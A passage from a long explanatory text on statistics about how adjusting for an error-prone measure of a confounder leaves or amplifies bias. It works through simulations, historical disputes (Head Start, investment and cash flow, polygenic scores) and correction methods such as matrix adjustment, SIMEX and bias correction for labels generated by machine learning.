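Suppose schooling (T) and ability (U) each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Each unit of schooling raises earnings by β = 1, and each unit of ability raises them by γ = 0.5. Recorded schooling equals true schooling plus noise with variance 0.25, so its variance is 1.25 and its reliability is 0.8.

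The noise doesn't change the covariance of schooling with earnings, which is β + γ × 0.5 = 1.25. The crude slope is therefore

1.25 / 1.25 = 1.0

This equals the true effect because attenuation lowers the slope by 0.2 and confounding by ability raises it by 0.2, even though the analyst has ignored both problems.

Now suppose the analyst adjusts for ability, measured without error. This removes the confounding completely. But it also removes a quarter of the variance of true schooling and none of the noise, just as adjusting for sales did to the heat ratings. The slope becomes

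1 × 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75

Adjusting perfectly for ability has turned a correct estimate into one that is 25 percent too low. Adjusting for a noisy ability test biases the estimate less because it removes less of the confounding that was offsetting the attenuation.

| Adjustment | Estimated effect of schooling |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Ability test with a reliability of 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Ability measured exactly | 0.75 |
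| True effect | 1.00 |

In Lam and Schoeni's data on Brazilian men, controlling for many family background variables lowered the estimated return to schooling from about 18 to 12 percent. The lower estimate is not necessarily closer to the truth, because controls correlated with schooling can increase the bias from measurement error while reducing the bias from missing ability. As Mellander recounts, Lam and Schoeni cited Welch (1975) and Griliches (1977), who had made this point, and rejected the conclusion that a third of the original estimate was due to confounding.

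In Mellander's formula, the fraction of the true return lost to noise is the noise's share of the variance in recorded schooling, divided by the share of that variance that the controls leave unexplained. If noise makes up 10 percent of the variance and family background explains 40 percent, controlling for family background raises the loss from 10 to about 17 percent of the true return. For a true return of 15 percent, that increase would account for about one of the six points by which the Brazilian estimate fell. It would account for more if there were more noise or if the controls explained more of the variance.

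Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with recorded exposures to chemicals, radiation or diet. Richardson, Keil and Cole (2021), in *Amplification of Bias Due to Exposure Measurement Error*, simulated cohorts of 20,000 people with a true effect of 1. In one case, half the variation in exposure left after adjustment was noise, and the confounder was closely related to exposure but had only a small negative effect on the outcome. The crude estimate was 0.58 and the adjusted one was 0.50. Confounding and noise both lowered the crude estimate, so they did not offset each other. Adjustment moved the estimate further from 1 because it strengthened the attenuation by more than it reduced the confounding. When the confounder's effect on the outcome was four times as strong, the crude estimate fell to 0.33 and adjustment helped.

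The estimate can get worse as an analyst adds covariates. In another simulation, five covariates influenced exposure. Four of them also affected the outcome, in ways that cancelled out, and the fifth had no effect on it. The estimate was 0.86 with no adjustment, 0.67 after adjusting for the first four, and 0.50 after adjusting for all five.

Many researchers decide which covariates to keep by checking whether each one changes the estimated treatment effect. Richardson and colleagues point out that this procedure would keep the fifth covariate, because the estimate can change because of stronger attenuation as well as weaker confounding. They advise against adjusting for variables that strongly predict the exposure but barely affect the outcome. Their warning does not apply when the treatment has no effect, because the noise then has no true effect to shrink. Adjustment is therefore safer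 for testing whether an effect exists than for measuring its size.

### What the direction of movement shows

When the 1972 assumptions or Zhang and Lee's conditions hold, and the analyst has recorded the treatment accurately, the true effect either equals the adjusted estimate or lies further from the crude estimate in the same direction. In the original hospital example, adjusting for the label lowers the drug's apparent harm from 0.24 to 0.112. The true harm is therefore at most 0.112, but the analyst cannot tell from this change alone whether the drug causes harm of 0.10, has no effect, or is beneficial.

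Adjustment gives stronger support for an effect when it moves the estimate away from zero. Suppose the same drug prevents 15 returns to hospital per 100 patients, whether or not they are severely ill. Because doctors give it mainly to severe patients, the crude comparison still shows 9 more returns per 100 treated patients. Adjusting for the label changes this to 3.8 fewer returns. If the conditions hold, the researcher can conclude that the drug prevents at least 3.8 returns per 100 patients, even though the label is a poor measure of severity. In a real study, sampling error would make this limit uncertain too.

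The same inference fails in the schooling example. Adjusting for the ability test moves the estimate from 1.00 to 0.81, which would suggest that the true effect is at most 0.81, but it is 1. Researchers can't distinguish this case from ordinary confounding by the direction of the change alone, so they also need evidence about how accurately the study recorded the treatment.

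## How often does imperfect adjustment produce a false finding?

Most studies report whether an effect is statistically significant as well as how large it is. By the usual convention, an estimate is significant if a treatment with no effect would produce one at least as far from zero less than 5 percent of the time. If estimates for useless treatments centre on zero, about 5 percent of studies of those treatments should therefore report a significant effect, a false positive known as a Type I error. Residual confounding shifts the centre away from zero, so the 5 percent rate no longer holds.

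In the linear example, the estimated effect of ice cream centres on 0.125 when the analyst adjusts for the heat ratings. If the outcome noise has variance 1, the analyst finds a significant effect 18 percent of the time with 100 days of data, 54 percent with 400 days and 90 percent with 1,000. If the analyst adjusted for thermometer readings instead, the rate would be 5 percent at every sample size. In the hospital example, if researchers adjust for the classifier's label, about 90 percent of studies with 1,000 patients will find that the useless drug does harm.

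Larger samples make a false finding more likely because a significance test compares the estimate with its standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. The standard error falls from 0.12 with 100 days to 0.04 with 1,000, while the estimate stays near 0.125. The test is working properly, because the coefficient of sales in a regression on sales and ratings does differ from zero. The mistake is to read this coefficient as the effect of ice cream.

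### Error rates in simulated studies

Westfall and Yarkoni simulated their version of the ice cream story using 120 summer days and temperature ratings with a reliability of 0.4. In one simulated dataset, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the ratings reduced it to 0.33, while adjusting for the temperature itself reduced it to −0.02. When they ran the simulation 10,000 times, the false link remained after adjustment for the ratings in 92 percent of runs.

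Westfall and Yarkoni also calculated error rates for conditions ranging from small laboratory experiments to population studies. The table shows most of their results. In each row, the confounder has the same correlation with the treatment as with the outcome. They assumed that the treatment was as noisy as the confounder, so the last column repeats the calculation for a treatment measured without error.

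| Cases | Correlation | Reliability of the proxy | False positives, treatment equally noisy | False positives, treatment exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 12% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7% | 8% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 44% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 48% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 16% | 19% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 76% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25% | 30% |

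The error rates rise down the table even though the confounding gets weaker, because the samples grow faster than the confounding shrinks. The largest studies, which readers tend to trust most, have the highest error rates. The rates for 120 cases are lower than the 92 percent in the ice cream simulation mainly because the confounding is weaker. Two correlations of 0.5 produce a crude correlation of only 0.25, about half the correlation between sales and deaths.

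Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, covered a wider range of conditions with 75 million simulated datasets, 10,000 for each of 7,500 combinations of settings. They used five sample sizes from 50 to 1,000, five correlations between treatment and confounder from 0 to 0.9, three strengths of the confounder's effect on the outcome, and four shapes of distribution. They also varied the reliability of each variable separately, from 0.5 to 0.95. The treatment never had an effect, but the average false-positive rate was 38 percent for three of the distributions and 37 percent for the other. These averages partly reflect the choice of settings, since three of the five correlations were 0.75 or higher.

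Their results for a reliability of 0.9 are more informative, because few social scientists would worry about a measure that good. Suppose the confounder explains a quarter of the variance in the outcome. If its correlation with the treatment is 0.75, the false-positive rate is 14 percent with 250 cases and 41 percent with 1,000. If the correlation is only 0.25, the rate is 7 percent even with 1,000 cases. (The column headings in the published table give lower correlations, but the rates fit the correlations listed in the article's text.) A good measure can therefore keep the false-positive rate low when the treatment and the confounder are only weakly correlated.

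Residual confounding can also produce a significant effect in the wrong direction. Brunner and Austin simulated 500 cases in which the confounder raised the outcome and the treatment lowered it. The confounder and treatment had a correlation of 0.9, and the confounder's measure had a reliability of 0.5. When the treatment's true effect was strongly negative, the regression estimate was also negative. When the true effect was around −0.76, the regression showed almost no effect. As the true effect moved from there toward zero, significant positive estimates became more common. For example, a true effect of −0.5 produces an estimate of about +0.24.

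They ran smaller simulations to check whether other methods have the same problem. With the same correlation and reliabilities but no true effect, logistic regression gave a false positive in 957 of 1,000 datasets, and a standard method for survival times did so in 994. Even when the confounder was measured exactly, replacing its values with their ranks led to a false positive in 544 of 1,000 datasets. When the records classified a yes-or-no confounder correctly only 60 percent of the time, the false positive rate was 99.5 percent. Discarding cases until every recorded group was the same size lowered the rate only to 91.9 percent, because the true confounder still differed between the groups.

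Psychologists often argue that two questionnaires measure different traits by showing in a regression that each predicts an outcome after adjustment for the other. This argument can fail in the same way. If both questionnaires measure one trait with independent noise, each contains some information about the trait that the other lacks, so both can be statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that this happens more than 65 percent of the time with 300 people, reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 between the trait and the outcome.

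### What the error rates leave out

The share of published findings that are false depends on these rates and on how many of the treatments that researchers study have no effect, which nobody knows. Westfall and Yarkoni conclude that a large proportion of claims based on this kind of adjustment are probably false. Their calculations show that the usual evidence for such claims is weak, but can't show how many are wrong.

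In *Problems with "incremental validity"*, a blog post about their paper, Gelman accepted the warning about residual confounding but disliked the emphasis on Type I errors. He doubts that effects are ever exactly zero, and if none are, no significant result is strictly a false positive. Yarkoni replied in the comments that they had used the standard framework so that other researchers would pay attention, and that people who attack more than one statistical dogma at a time tend to be ignored.

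The estimates are wrong too, so Gelman's objection doesn't remove the problem. Westfall and Yarkoni give an example in which the true correlation between treatment and outcome, with the confounder held constant, is 0.01. With 100 cases, strong confounding and reliabilities of 0.4, the average estimate is 0.22, and 95 percent of the estimates lie between 0.02 and 0.40. A researcher who ignored significance and reported only the estimate would still report a noticeable relationship when the true one is negligible. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which represent the measurement error explicitly, but Gelman is sceptical of how researchers use them.

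### Does moderate reliability do the most harm?

Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false positives are most common when reliability is moderate, typically between 0.3 and 0.7, and that the rate returns to 5 percent as reliability approaches 0 or 1. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that a noisier proxy leaves more confounding behind. Zoh and colleagues worried about what this pattern would mean for nutrition research, where many measures have modest reliability. If a moderately reliable measure of a confounder did more harm than a completely unreliable one, researchers might do better not to record some confounders at all.

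The answer depends on which variable's reliability changes. Let r be the correlation between the true treatment and the confounder, and s the correlation between the confounder and the outcome. The proxy has reliability λ, and the recorded treatment has reliability λ_T. If the treatment has no effect and the errors are independent, the correlation between recorded treatment and outcome after adjusting for the proxy is

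partial correlation = r s √λ_T (1 − λ) / √((1 − λ λ_T r²)(1 − λ s²))

At a given sample size, a larger partial correlation means more false positives. Noise in the proxy increases it through the factor 1 − λ, while noise in the treatment reduces it through √λ_T. Westfall and Yarkoni gave both variables the same reliability, so the top of the fraction contains √λ(1 − λ). This expression is zero when λ is 0 or 1 and largest when λ is one third. (The denominator moves the peak higher when the correlations are strong.)

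With 3,000 cases and correlations of 0.3, the false-positive rate depends heavily on whether the treatment is also measured with error. If the treatment and the proxy have the same reliability, the rate is 29 percent at a reliability of 0.1, 48 percent at 0.4 and 16 percent at 0.8. If the treatment is measured exactly, the rates at the same proxy reliabilities are 99, 87 and 19 percent. The 29 percent rate is lower because the recorded treatment is nearly pure noise and hardly correlates with anything, not because the adjustment works better, and the study would miss most real effects too.

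Zoh and colleagues prove that a better measure of the confounder always reduces the false correlation when the treatment is measured exactly, and the formula shows the same for any fixed reliability of the treatment. This removes the supposed reason for leaving out a mediocre measure. The result doesn't refute Westfall and Yarkoni's curve, which Zoh and colleagues reproduce under the same assumption. They call that assumption arbitrary, although it roughly describes a survey that measures both variables with one question each. Brunner and Austin had already varied the two reliabilities separately and found that noise in the confounder raises the error rate, while noise in the treatment lowers it.

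The proof applies to linear models with independent errors. Errors can also be correlated. In Brunner and Austin's example, people who exaggerate how much they exercise may also understate how many snacks they eat. This correlation adds its own bias, and the formula above no longer holds.

### A warning that researchers kept repeating

Brunner and Austin trace the concern back at least to Stouffer (1936), who observed that error in the controlled variables can bias partial correlations. By 1938, Ronald Fisher had warned readers of a widely used statistics textbook about it. Daniel Kahneman discussed the problem in *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable* (1965), and Paul Meehl treated it more broadly in *Nuisance Variables and the Ex Post Facto Design* (1970). Brunner and Austin complain that textbooks still teach ordinary regression with examples whose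 variables clearly contain error.

Researchers know the true effect in a simulation but not in a real study, so people can disagree for decades about whether an observed association is causal or due to leftover confounding.

### Did Head Start harm children?

Head Start is an American preschool programme for disadvantaged children that began in 1965. In 1969, the Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University carried out the first national evaluation. According to *Evaluating Project Head Start* (Barnow, 1973), the evaluators tested former participants from 104 centres in the first three grades of school and compared them with other eligible children from the same neighbourhoods. They matched the groups on age, sex, ethnicity and kindergarten attendance, then adjusted for socioeconomic status with an index based on the household head's occupation and education.

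Most of their analyses showed no effect or a negative effect for summer programmes, and a small positive effect for year-round programmes. They recommended phasing out the summer programmes.

Brunner and Austin recount an objection that Campbell and Erlebacher raised in 1970. Head Start children came from poorer families than the comparison children, and the index measured this disadvantage with error. The regression therefore attributed part of the disadvantage's effect to Head Start, making the programme look harmful.

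Barnow's figures suggest that this bias could have been large enough to matter. Among first-graders from two-parent families in the summer programme, Barnow estimated from recorded background alone that, without Head Start, participants would have scored 0.76 points lower on an ability test than the comparison group, equivalent to almost 4 IQ points. If, as an illustration, noise left a third of the confounding in place, adjustment would have removed the other two-thirds, or 0.76 points, and left about 0.38. Barnow's estimate of the programme's effect on white children in this sample was −0.36, so leftover confounding of that size could account for all of it.

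However, Barnow warned that the direction of the bias depends on how the centres chose children. If they had ranked families by the recorded index and admitted the lower half, adjusting for the index would have removed the confounding, as it does when doctors prescribe based on a patient's record. Nobody knew how the centres had chosen, so Barnow concluded that the Westinghouse data could never settle the question of bias.

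In his own reanalysis, Barnow replaced the index with a longer list of background variables and allowed the effect to differ between ethnic groups. He found that Black children gained the equivalent of 4 to 10 IQ points in three of four first-grade samples. He also found gains for white children in families headed by the mother. These results came from better controls, not from a correction for measurement error.

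Later researchers did model the error. Magidson (1977), in *Toward a Causal Model Approach for Adjusting for Preexisting Differences*, obtained small positive estimates but cautioned that the model was one of many possible. Bentler and Woodward (1978), in *A Head Start Reevaluation*, reanalysed the same data with several models and could not reject an effect of zero in any of them. Magidson and Sorbom (1980), in *Adjusting for Confounding Factors in Quasi-Experiments*, treated the participants and the comparison group as potentially separate populations and again found no support for the evaluators' strong conclusions.

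Brunner and Austin say that the reanalyses ruled out harm and left disagreement only about whether the summer programme benefited white children. Bentler and Woodward's test doesn't rule out a small harm, because data compatible with no effect may also be compatible with a small harm. But the apparent evidence of harm depended on treating the index as an exact measure of family background.

### Does cash flow drive investment?

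Economists in corporate finance disagree about why some firms invest more than others. They often measure a firm's investment opportunities by Tobin's q, the market value of the firm divided by the cost of replacing its capital. When q is high, investors value the firm at more than its buildings and machines would cost, so expansion should pay. According to the standard theory, once q is known, the firm's cash flow should not help predict its investment.

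Regressions repeatedly find that firms with more cash flow invest more, even after adjustment for q, a measure of investment opportunities. One interpretation is that many firms can't borrow as much as they would like, so they invest more when they have earned more cash. Abel instead attributes the result to measurement error in q combined with a positive correlation between q and cash flow. On this view, cash flow also indicates good investment opportunities, so its coefficient picks up the part of their influence that the noisy q misses.

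Suppose measured q has a reliability of 0.5 and true q has a correlation of 0.5 with cash flow. The remaining share θ is then 0.57. If true q and cash flow both have variance 1 and true q has an effect of 1, the regression gives measured q a coefficient of 0.43 and cash flow a coefficient of 0.29. Both are positive, as in the published studies, although cash flow has no effect.

Abel's calculation shows that error in q is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it explains every instance. Some firms may be short of credit, and the coefficient on cash flow would then combine a real effect with leftover confounding. A larger sample of firms would not separate the two, so economists need evidence about how accurately they have measured q.

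### Can a polygenic score control for genetics?

Parents with more education tend to have children who do better in exams. The parents' education may help the children, but parents also pass on genes that influence how well both generations do at school. To separate these explanations, researchers adjust for a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. This score is a confounder predicted from DNA instead of text or images.

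The web page *Regression To The Mean Fallacies* criticises researchers who add a polygenic score to a regression, claim to have controlled for genetics, and attribute everything that remains to the environment. The score usually captures much less than half of a trait's genetic variation.

*Polygenic Scores of Executive Function Provide Limited Support for Genetic Confounding* (2025) reports that scores for educational attainment, which are among the best, predict 12 to 16 percent of its variance. That is close to the maximum for scores that add up common variants. But this maximum is typically only about half of the genetic influence that twin and family studies find, because it leaves out rare variants and interactions between genes. If we treat the missing half as classical noise, the score's reliability λ is about 0.5. The remaining share θ is never smaller than 1 − λ, so adjustment leaves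 at least about half of the genetic confounding.

Most other scores predict only a few percent of a trait's variance. If genes account for 40 percent of the variance and the score predicts 3 percent, its reliability as a measure of genetic influence is 0.075, and more than 90 percent of the confounding remains. An estimate that barely changes after adjustment for such a score is therefore weak evidence against genetic confounding. *Polygenic Scores of Executive Function* makes the same point about earlier studies that inferred there was no genetic confounding, and calls their conclusions "likely premature". Its own data gave limited support for such confounding, but its scores had the same weakness.

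Some researchers now try to account for the part of a confounder that their measure misses. *Genetic sensitivity analysis* (2021) estimates how far the estimated effect of a mother's education would fall if the child's genetic score captured as much genetic influence as twin studies imply. *Gene-environment correlations and genetic confounding* (2023) applies this method to media use and mental health, because current scores probably understate genetic confounding.

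These calculations assume that the score contains only genetic influence and noise, which may not be true. Researchers estimate the weights in a score from large surveys of DNA and traits. *An Updated Polygenic Index Repository* (2025) explains that these weights contain sampling error and also reflect associations that may not be causal. For instance, a variant that is more common in a prosperous region might appear to raise educational attainment. *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* (2025) adds that researchers often include many weakly associated variants to make a score more accurate, and that these variants are plausibly more prone to such confounding.

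A score of this kind partly measures the environment people grew up in. Adjusting for it can remove some of the real effect of parents' education along with the genetic confounding, just as adjusting for the heat ratings overcorrected when they also reflected ice cream sales. Adjusting for a polygenic score can therefore leave a genetic association in place or remove one that was partly environmental.

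## How can the confounding be removed when the error is known or can be measured?

An analyst who knows how much error a proxy contains can invert the formulas for residual confounding to calculate the estimate that adjusting for the true confounder would have given. This doesn't require knowing the confounder's true value for any single case.

### Subtracting the noise variance

In the linear example, the regression on sales and ratings solves two equations, in which noise affects only the 1.25:

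1.0 b_T + 0.5 b_W = 0.5

0.5 b_T + 1.25 b_W = 1.0

Suppose the analyst knows from repeated ratings that the ratings have a reliability of 0.8. Noise then contributes 0.25 to their variance of 1.25, and subtracting it leaves 1.0, the variance of the true temperature. Solving the equations with this variance gives b_W = 1 and b_T = 0, the true effects of temperature and ice cream.

Pearl writes this correction as a single formula:

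effect of T = [Cov(T, Y) − Cov(T, W) Cov(W, Y) / V] / [Var(T) − Cov(T, W)² / V]

with V = Var(W) − Var(noise)

In the example V is 1, so the numerator is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1/1 = 0. Ordinary regression uses the ratings' total variance, 1.25, in place of V, which gives the earlier estimate of 0.125. The formula also works when people avoid the ends of the rating scale, because V is the part of the ratings' variance that comes from temperature, in whatever units the ratings have. For the compressed ratings from earlier, W = 0.5U + noise with a noise variance of 0.1, V is 0.25 and the numerator is 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5/0.25 = 0.

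The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the outcome noise has variance 1 and the raters' noise is normally distributed, the corrected estimate needs about 1.4 times as many days of data as a regression on the true temperature to reach the same standard error. With a reliability of 0.4, it needs 4.5 times as many. Pearl therefore warns against treating the correction as a substitute for accurate measurement, and adds that if the figure used for the error is wrong, some bias remains however large the sample is.

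The formula also assumes classical error, which leakage violates. In the earlier leakage example, where the ratings also reflected the queues at the ice cream stands, a leak of 0.5 gave a false effect of −0.25. Subtracting the noise variance changes this to −0.5, because the noise had been weakening the overcorrection.

### Recovering the true counts from wrong labels

For a yes-or-no confounder, the analyst needs two error rates instead of a noise variance. Pearl describes a method for this case, called "matrix adjustment" or "effect restoration", adapted from the epidemiologists Greenland and Lash. He and Manabu Kuroki developed it further in 2014.

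The first step is to write the error rates as a matrix. In the hospital example, the classifier is right about 90 percent of the severe patients and 90 percent of the others:

| | Truly severe | Truly not severe |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled severe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Labelled not severe | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Now take the patients who received the drug and later returned to hospital. Of all 10,000 patients, 2,180 belong to this group and have the label "severe", a share of 0.218. Another 420 belong to it and have the label "not severe", a share of 0.042. Let s and m be the unknown shares that are truly severe and truly not severe. Since the errors are nondifferential, the same matrix applies within this group:

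0.9 s + 0.1 m = 0.218

0.1 s + 0.9 m = 0.042

Solving the two equations is the same as inverting the matrix. The inverse has 1.125 on its diagonal and −0.125 elsewhere, so

s = 1.125 × 0.218 − 0.125 × 0.042 = 0.24

m = −0.125 × 0.218 + 1.125 × 0.042 = 0.02

Therefore, 2,400 of the 10,000 patients were severe, took the drug and returned, which matches the true number. The analyst repeats the calculation for the other combinations of treatment and outcome.

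| Group | Labelled severe | Labelled not severe | Recovered severe | Recovered not severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, returned | 2,180 | 420 | 2,400 | 200 |
| Drug, did not return | 1,520 | 880 | 1,600 | 800 |
| No drug, returned | 620 | 780 | 600 | 800 |
| No drug, did not return | 680 | 2,920 | 400 | 3,200 |

The last step is ordinary stratification on the recovered counts. Among severe patients, 2,400 of 4,000 returned with the drug and 600 of 1,000 without it, or 60 percent in both cases. Among the other patients, 20 percent returned in both cases. The false effect of 0.112 has disappeared, although the analyst still can't tell which patients are severe. Pearl remarks that one might have expected such uncertain records to yield only a range of possible effects, not a single correct figure.

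The inverse matrix also shows how much precision the correction loses. For a classifier that is right 60 percent of the time, the inverse would have entries of 3 and −2, so the correction would magnify chance variation in the observed counts several times over. If the classifier assigned labels by coin toss, the matrix would have no inverse, because the labels would contain no information.

This correction requires the matrix to be right for every group. Suppose the classifier's 1,000 mistakes are instead 500 treated severe patients labelled "not severe" and 500 untreated mild patients labelled "severe". The overall error rates are still 10 percent, so the analyst uses the same inverse, but it only reduces the false effect from 0.133 to 0.053. If the mistakes go the other way, with 500 treated mild patients labelled "severe" and 500 untreated severe patients labelled "not severe", the calculation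 gives −200 mild patients who took the drug and returned. A negative count is impossible, so the analyst can at least tell that some assumption is false. Pearl's remedy for differential error is to use a separate matrix for each combination of treatment and outcome, which requires the eight error rates discussed earlier.

Pearl also explains that the method uses the chance of each label given the truth, rather than the chance of each truth given the label, because the first is more likely to carry over between populations. If the classifier has the same error rates in a hospital where 10 percent of cases are severe, the share of "severe" labels that are correct falls from 90 to 50 percent.

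### Smoking, heart scans and sepsis

*Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification* (Lee and Wood-Doughty, 2024) applied matrix adjustment to a real medical question. Feng and colleagues had found that intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, were less likely to die within 28 days if they had transthoracic echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Smoking might confound this result, since it may affect both the risk of death and the decision to scan. The hospital database, MIMIC-III, has no explicit record of smoking, but it contains doctors' notes.

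Lee and Wood-Doughty trained a classifier on 398 notes from a different dataset. Lung specialists had labelled each patient as a past smoker, current smoker, non-smoker or unknown. The classifier agreed with the specialists on 86.1 percent of 101 test notes from the same source. This figure is high mainly because 63 of the notes were labelled "unknown", and the classifier got 61 of those right. It got 26 of the other 38 right, or 68 percent, and recognised only 4 of the 11 current smokers.

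They turned these test results into a four-by-four error matrix. The analysis also had 39 other covariates, which created too many groups to correct the counts in each one, so they fitted regression models for death, the scan and the predicted smoking status. They then applied the inverse of the error matrix to the probabilities from those models.

The corrected odds ratio was 0.89 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 0.98), meaning the odds of death were 11 percent lower with the scan. Feng and colleagues' five methods had given odds ratios from 0.64 to 0.84. Lee and Wood-Doughty say they can't tell from this comparison whether smoking was a confounder. The earlier estimates came from different models, so the difference may have nothing to do with smoking.

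To see where the uncertainty came from, they drew new datasets at random from the original ones and repeated the analysis.

| Data resampled | 95 percent interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 4,735 patients in the analysis | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| 101 test notes | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Both | 0.60 to 0.98 |

Resampling the test notes produced an interval seven times as wide as resampling the patients, because a few test notes can change the correction substantially. For example, the classifier found 93 current smokers in the hospital data. In the test, it recognised 4 of 11 current smokers and never gave the label wrongly, so the correction in effect raises the hospital count to 93 × 11/4, or about 256. If it had recognised one more in the test, the figure would be 205, and with one fewer it would be 341. Labelling more notes would reduce this uncertainty, but adding more hospital patients would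 not.

Even the wide interval probably understates the uncertainty. It rests on only ten resamples of each dataset, and Lee and Wood-Doughty discarded 64 patients for whom the classifier made no prediction. Counting those patients as "unknown" changes the odds ratio from 0.89 to 0.82, well outside the interval from resampling patients. There may also be a numerical problem, because they report a risk ratio of 0.88 for the same comparison. An odds ratio below 1 is always lower than the corresponding risk ratio, so the two figures can't both be right.

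The method assumes that the classifier has the same error rates in both datasets. Lee and Wood-Doughty don't expect this to hold exactly, but find the resampling somewhat reassuring. However, resampling the test notes shows only how the error rates might vary by chance within that source, not how they change when another hospital's doctors write the notes. They suggest labelling some of the MIMIC notes, which would test the assumption directly.

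They also assume nondifferential error, which they call plausible but uncertain. This assumption would fail if, for example, doctors recorded less history for patients who died soon after admission. The classifier also labelled a quarter of the hospital patients "unknown", a category that describes the note rather than the patient. Even a perfect correction would recover only what a specialist could tell from the note, so smoking could still confound the comparison among patients whose notes don't mention it.

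A current model would probably classify the notes more accurately than Clinical BERT, the 2019 language model used here, but a correction would still be needed. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) had two newer models rate interview answers for qualities such as clarity and relevance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with human raters was 0.74 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Measuring a better model's error rate also requires a larger test. If the model recognised all 11 current smokers in the test notes, its true success rate could still be as low as 72 percent.

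### Adding noise in order to remove it

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) finds the correction by simulation rather than by solving for it. The analyst adds random noise to the proxy, records how the estimate changes as the noise grows, and extends that trend back to where the proxy would have no noise.

In the linear example, the ratings have a noise variance of 0.25, and the false effect is 0.125. Doubling the noise variance raises the false effect to 0.20, and tripling it raises the effect to 0.25. A straight line through the first two points, extended back to zero noise, gives 0.05. A quadratic curve through all three gives 0.025. The exact curve, given by the formula for θ, reaches zero. SIMEX therefore usually removes most but not all of the bias, and how much it removes depends on how well the chosen curve fits.

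SIMEX can handle a noisy confounder, but the analyst must know the noise variance, and the standard version requires the confounder to be continuous. A variant, MC-SIMEX, handles categorical confounders by randomly changing more of the labels. Lee and Wood-Doughty tried it on the smoking data and got an odds ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.00. When they resampled only the test notes, the estimate stayed between 0.90 and 0.91. They could not explain this stability, so the narrower interval is weak evidence that MC-SIMEX is more accurate.

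*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* notes that researchers sometimes use SIMEX and regression calibration even when they have true values for part of their sample. Both methods assume nondifferential error, an assumption the researchers could avoid by using those true values.

### Small errors in large datasets

*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation of 25,000 cases in which 1.2 percent of the labels were wrong. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the label's coefficient contained the true value only about 5 percent of the time. The interval was about the right width, but bias had shifted its centre. The paper recommends that researchers report the false-positive rate (the share of all cases wrongly labelled "yes") multiplied by the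 square root of the sample size. With a rate of 1 percent, this figure is 0.1 for 100 cases and 10 for a million. The higher it is, the larger the bias is relative to the standard error.

Their first remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. When errors are rare, the bias is approximately the false-positive rate times the label's coefficient, divided by a measure of how much the label varies independently of the other regressors. A modest validation sample is enough to estimate the false-positive rate. In a simulation with 1,000 hand-labelled cases, the corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time.

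They then applied the correction to 1.27 million American job advertisements from January 2022. A language model had labelled each one as offering remote work or not, with an error rate of 1.8 percent on test data. Within each occupation, they regressed the log of the advertised wage on this label. The average size of the coefficient was 0.226 without the correction and 0.337 with it. Only 17.3 percent of the uncorrected coefficients fell within the corrected 95 percent intervals.

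The change can be this large because remote work is rare in some occupations. If 3 percent of an occupation's advertisements really offer it and the model wrongly labels another 1 percent as remote, a quarter of the positive labels are wrong, and the estimated wage difference shrinks by about a quarter. This makes the correction sensitive to the false-positive rate within each occupation. If the model makes fewer such mistakes where remote work is rare, using a single rate measured across all occupations will overcorrect.

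Battaglia and colleagues' correction also covers the coefficients of accurately measured variables in a regression with a predicted control, but it assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with the other regressors. A misclassified yes-or-no confounder violates this assumption even when its errors are nondifferential. In the hospital example, 80 percent of treated patients are severe but only 74 percent are labeled severe, while 20 percent of untreated patients are severe and 26 percent are labeled severe. The labels therefore understate severity among treated patients and overstate it among untreated patients. The correction lowers the drug's false effect only from 0.112 to 0.079. Even if just 1 percent of the labels were wrong, it would remove only about half of the bias. Battaglia and colleagues say a more complicated formula can relax the assumption, but matrix adjustment is safer for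 confounders.

A similar condition affects the confidence intervals. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) shows that a natural way to resample the data is generally invalid unless the true label is independent of the other covariates. A confounder never meets this condition, because it is related to the treatment, which is one of those covariates. The paper proposes resampling the true and predicted labels together, which works without that condition. For researchers without extensive validation data, *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates* (Christensen and Hansen, 2026) provides a guide and a software package.

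Battaglia and colleagues' second remedy is a joint likelihood. The researcher writes one statistical model of how the hidden variable produces the raw data and how it affects the outcome, then estimates both parts together. They tried this on the time diaries of 916 chief executives, from which an earlier study had calculated an index of management behaviour. With the full diaries, both the usual method and the joint model gave the index a coefficient of about 0.40 in a regression for company sales. With only a tenth of each diary, the usual method gave 0.21 and the joint model 0.44.

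The same regression controlled for the number of employees, which the companies reported directly. When the diaries were cut, the usual method's coefficient for employees rose from 1.21 to 1.24, as expected if it included part of the index's effect. The joint model gave 1.20 with both the full and the cut diaries. A joint model can therefore keep a noisy control from biasing a treatment's coefficient, if the researcher can describe how the raw data arise. That is feasible for word counts or diary entries but much harder when a language model returns only a score.

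### Combining many predictions with a few true values

A researcher who can find out the true confounder for a random part of the study has a further option, which needs no assumption about the pattern of errors. (Such a sample can also train a prediction that includes the treatment as an input, as described earlier.)

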